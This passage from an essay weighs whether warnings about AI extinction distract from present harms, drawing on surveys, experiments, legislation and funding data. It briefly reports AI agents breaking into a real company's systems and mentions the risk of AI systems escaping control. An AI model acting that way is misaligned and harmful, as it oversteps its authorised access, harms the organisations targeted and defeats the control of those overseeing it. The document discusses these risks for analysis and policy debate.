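A view can be correct even when few people hold it, as was once true of opposition to slavery. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask whether a clash between utilitarianism and our intuitions counts against the theory or the intuitions, which a survey can't answer. Most participants had probably never thought about population ethics. In the experiments by Schubert and colleagues, a one-paragraph reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Answers that depend this much on the wording are weak evidence about which view is true. The experts' agreement is also weak evidence, because people who already thought extinction uniquely bad were more likely to join the field.

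Unpopularity matters more when we ask who should decide. A surgeon may be right that you need an operation, but she still needs your consent, and her expertise is less of a substitute for that consent the more the operation would change your life. Researchers don't need majority approval to study extinction or to argue that it matters most, but they have a much weaker claim to impose large sacrifices on people who rank it sixth when comparing it with problems like healthcare and poverty.

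### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

"Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, compared warnings of AI catastrophe to a magician's sleight of hand that distracts from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

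Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already worried that stories about superintelligence draw attention away from pressing issues. One pointed out that such stories are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that wealthy people in the global North choose which danger counts as the most important, while misinformation has already done damage in countries such as Kenya.

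The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to the editors in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. To dismiss the danger from AI, the editors would have needed to be extremely confident that it was tiny, and leading researchers in the field thought it was not.

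Price is right that the editors couldn't justify that much confidence. But they were complaining about time and attention, and his principle is about when to take a danger seriously, not how much time to give it. He recognises that money and time are limited, and recommends that the same community work on both kinds of risk, partly because early decisions about AI will limit later ones. This is good advice if the two kinds of work overlap, but auditing a hiring program for racial bias does little to stop an AI system from escaping control.

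### Does reading about extinction make people care less about present harms?

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

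Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
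| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (p below 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the −0.42 effect suggests distraction, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. The unadjusted p-value for the June result implies a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a large drop but not a small one. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

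Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) studied 4,032 participants in *Caring for present and future generations alike*. They found that people who scored high on a scale of longtermist beliefs also cared more than the general population about people alive now, including those outside their own group, and about nature. People can say they care without acting on it, and the participants were members of the public, not the people who run foundations or AI companies. But the result counts against the idea that caring about the far future usually makes people callous about the present.

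### Money, laws and institutions

People can worry about extinction and present harms at once, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. An editor may drop a story about biased software to run one about extinction, and an experiment can't detect this if researchers choose the headlines that everyone reads. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the simple claim that talk of extinction crowds out individuals' concern about present harms, but notes that they don't settle how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

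To test the claim about institutions, we'd need to know whether talk of extinction adds more to the total effort than it takes up. Suppose a parliament holds 10 hearings a year on present harms from AI. If alarm about extinction raises the total to 12 hearings but takes up 5 of them, present harms get 7, which is 3 fewer than before. If it raises the total to 20 and takes up 8, present harms get 12, which is 2 more. Nobody seems to have measured this well, so the best evidence comes from particular laws and budgets.

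The laws mostly count against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act already covered hiring and credit decisions, and legislators kept those rules when they later added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. In autumn 2025, California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risks from AI and another on companion chatbots, about two weeks apart. In the same year, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, whereas the White House's 2026 accord on superintelligence is voluntary. In Britain, a House of Lords committee told policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of apocalypse distract them. Present harms have clearly kept a place in the law, though none of this shows what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

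Britain also provides some evidence for the critics. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks rather than on bias. But those risks included fraud and child sexual abuse, crimes people already use AI to commit, so the government was not simply choosing future dangers over present ones.

There is less evidence on whether concern about extinction diverts money from present harms. In 2021, Open Philanthropy planned to give $300 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, most of which fight disease and poverty. That was more than all its grants for work on AI risk up to then. A donor who lost interest in extinction might give more to malaria nets and nothing to research on biased software, which would help people alive today but not the people the critics of AI have in mind.

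### The charge in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, set off a new round of alarm in September 2026 with a Twitter thread warning about AI. By then AI agents had already broken into a real company's systems, which made it harder to separate fears of a future catastrophe from present risks. Some sceptics questioned the people giving the warnings. A writer for Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, noted that Coxon had spent formative years among London's rationalists. The writer called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mix of absurd ideas, and said it gave him pause that so many people who fear AI believe them. But he added that this wouldn't show that AI is fine. He is right, and his doubts about the community are a reason to seek evidence from outside it, such as independent tests of what AI systems do.

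In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) describes two groups of scientifically literate people who expect catastrophe, one from climate change and one from AI, and finds it peculiar that they hardly interact. People increasingly see the first group as left of centre and the second as right-wing libertarian. He thinks those who fear AI show little curiosity about why the climate movement has failed. In his view, it failed because people disagree about who should pay, how much risk to accept and what kind of society they want, and any attempt to make AI serve "our" goals will meet the same disagreements.

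On this account, the people who worry about extinction go wrong by treating a political problem as a technical one, not by giving extinction too much attention. That criticism fits a researcher who works only on the behaviour of models better than it fits the employees and executives who spent that summer asking governments to help them slow down. Schliesser also doesn't measure how far the two groups overlap. In Syropoulos, Law and Young's survey of the public, people with longtermist beliefs cared more about nature than others did, so there may be more potential allies than either movement has noticed.
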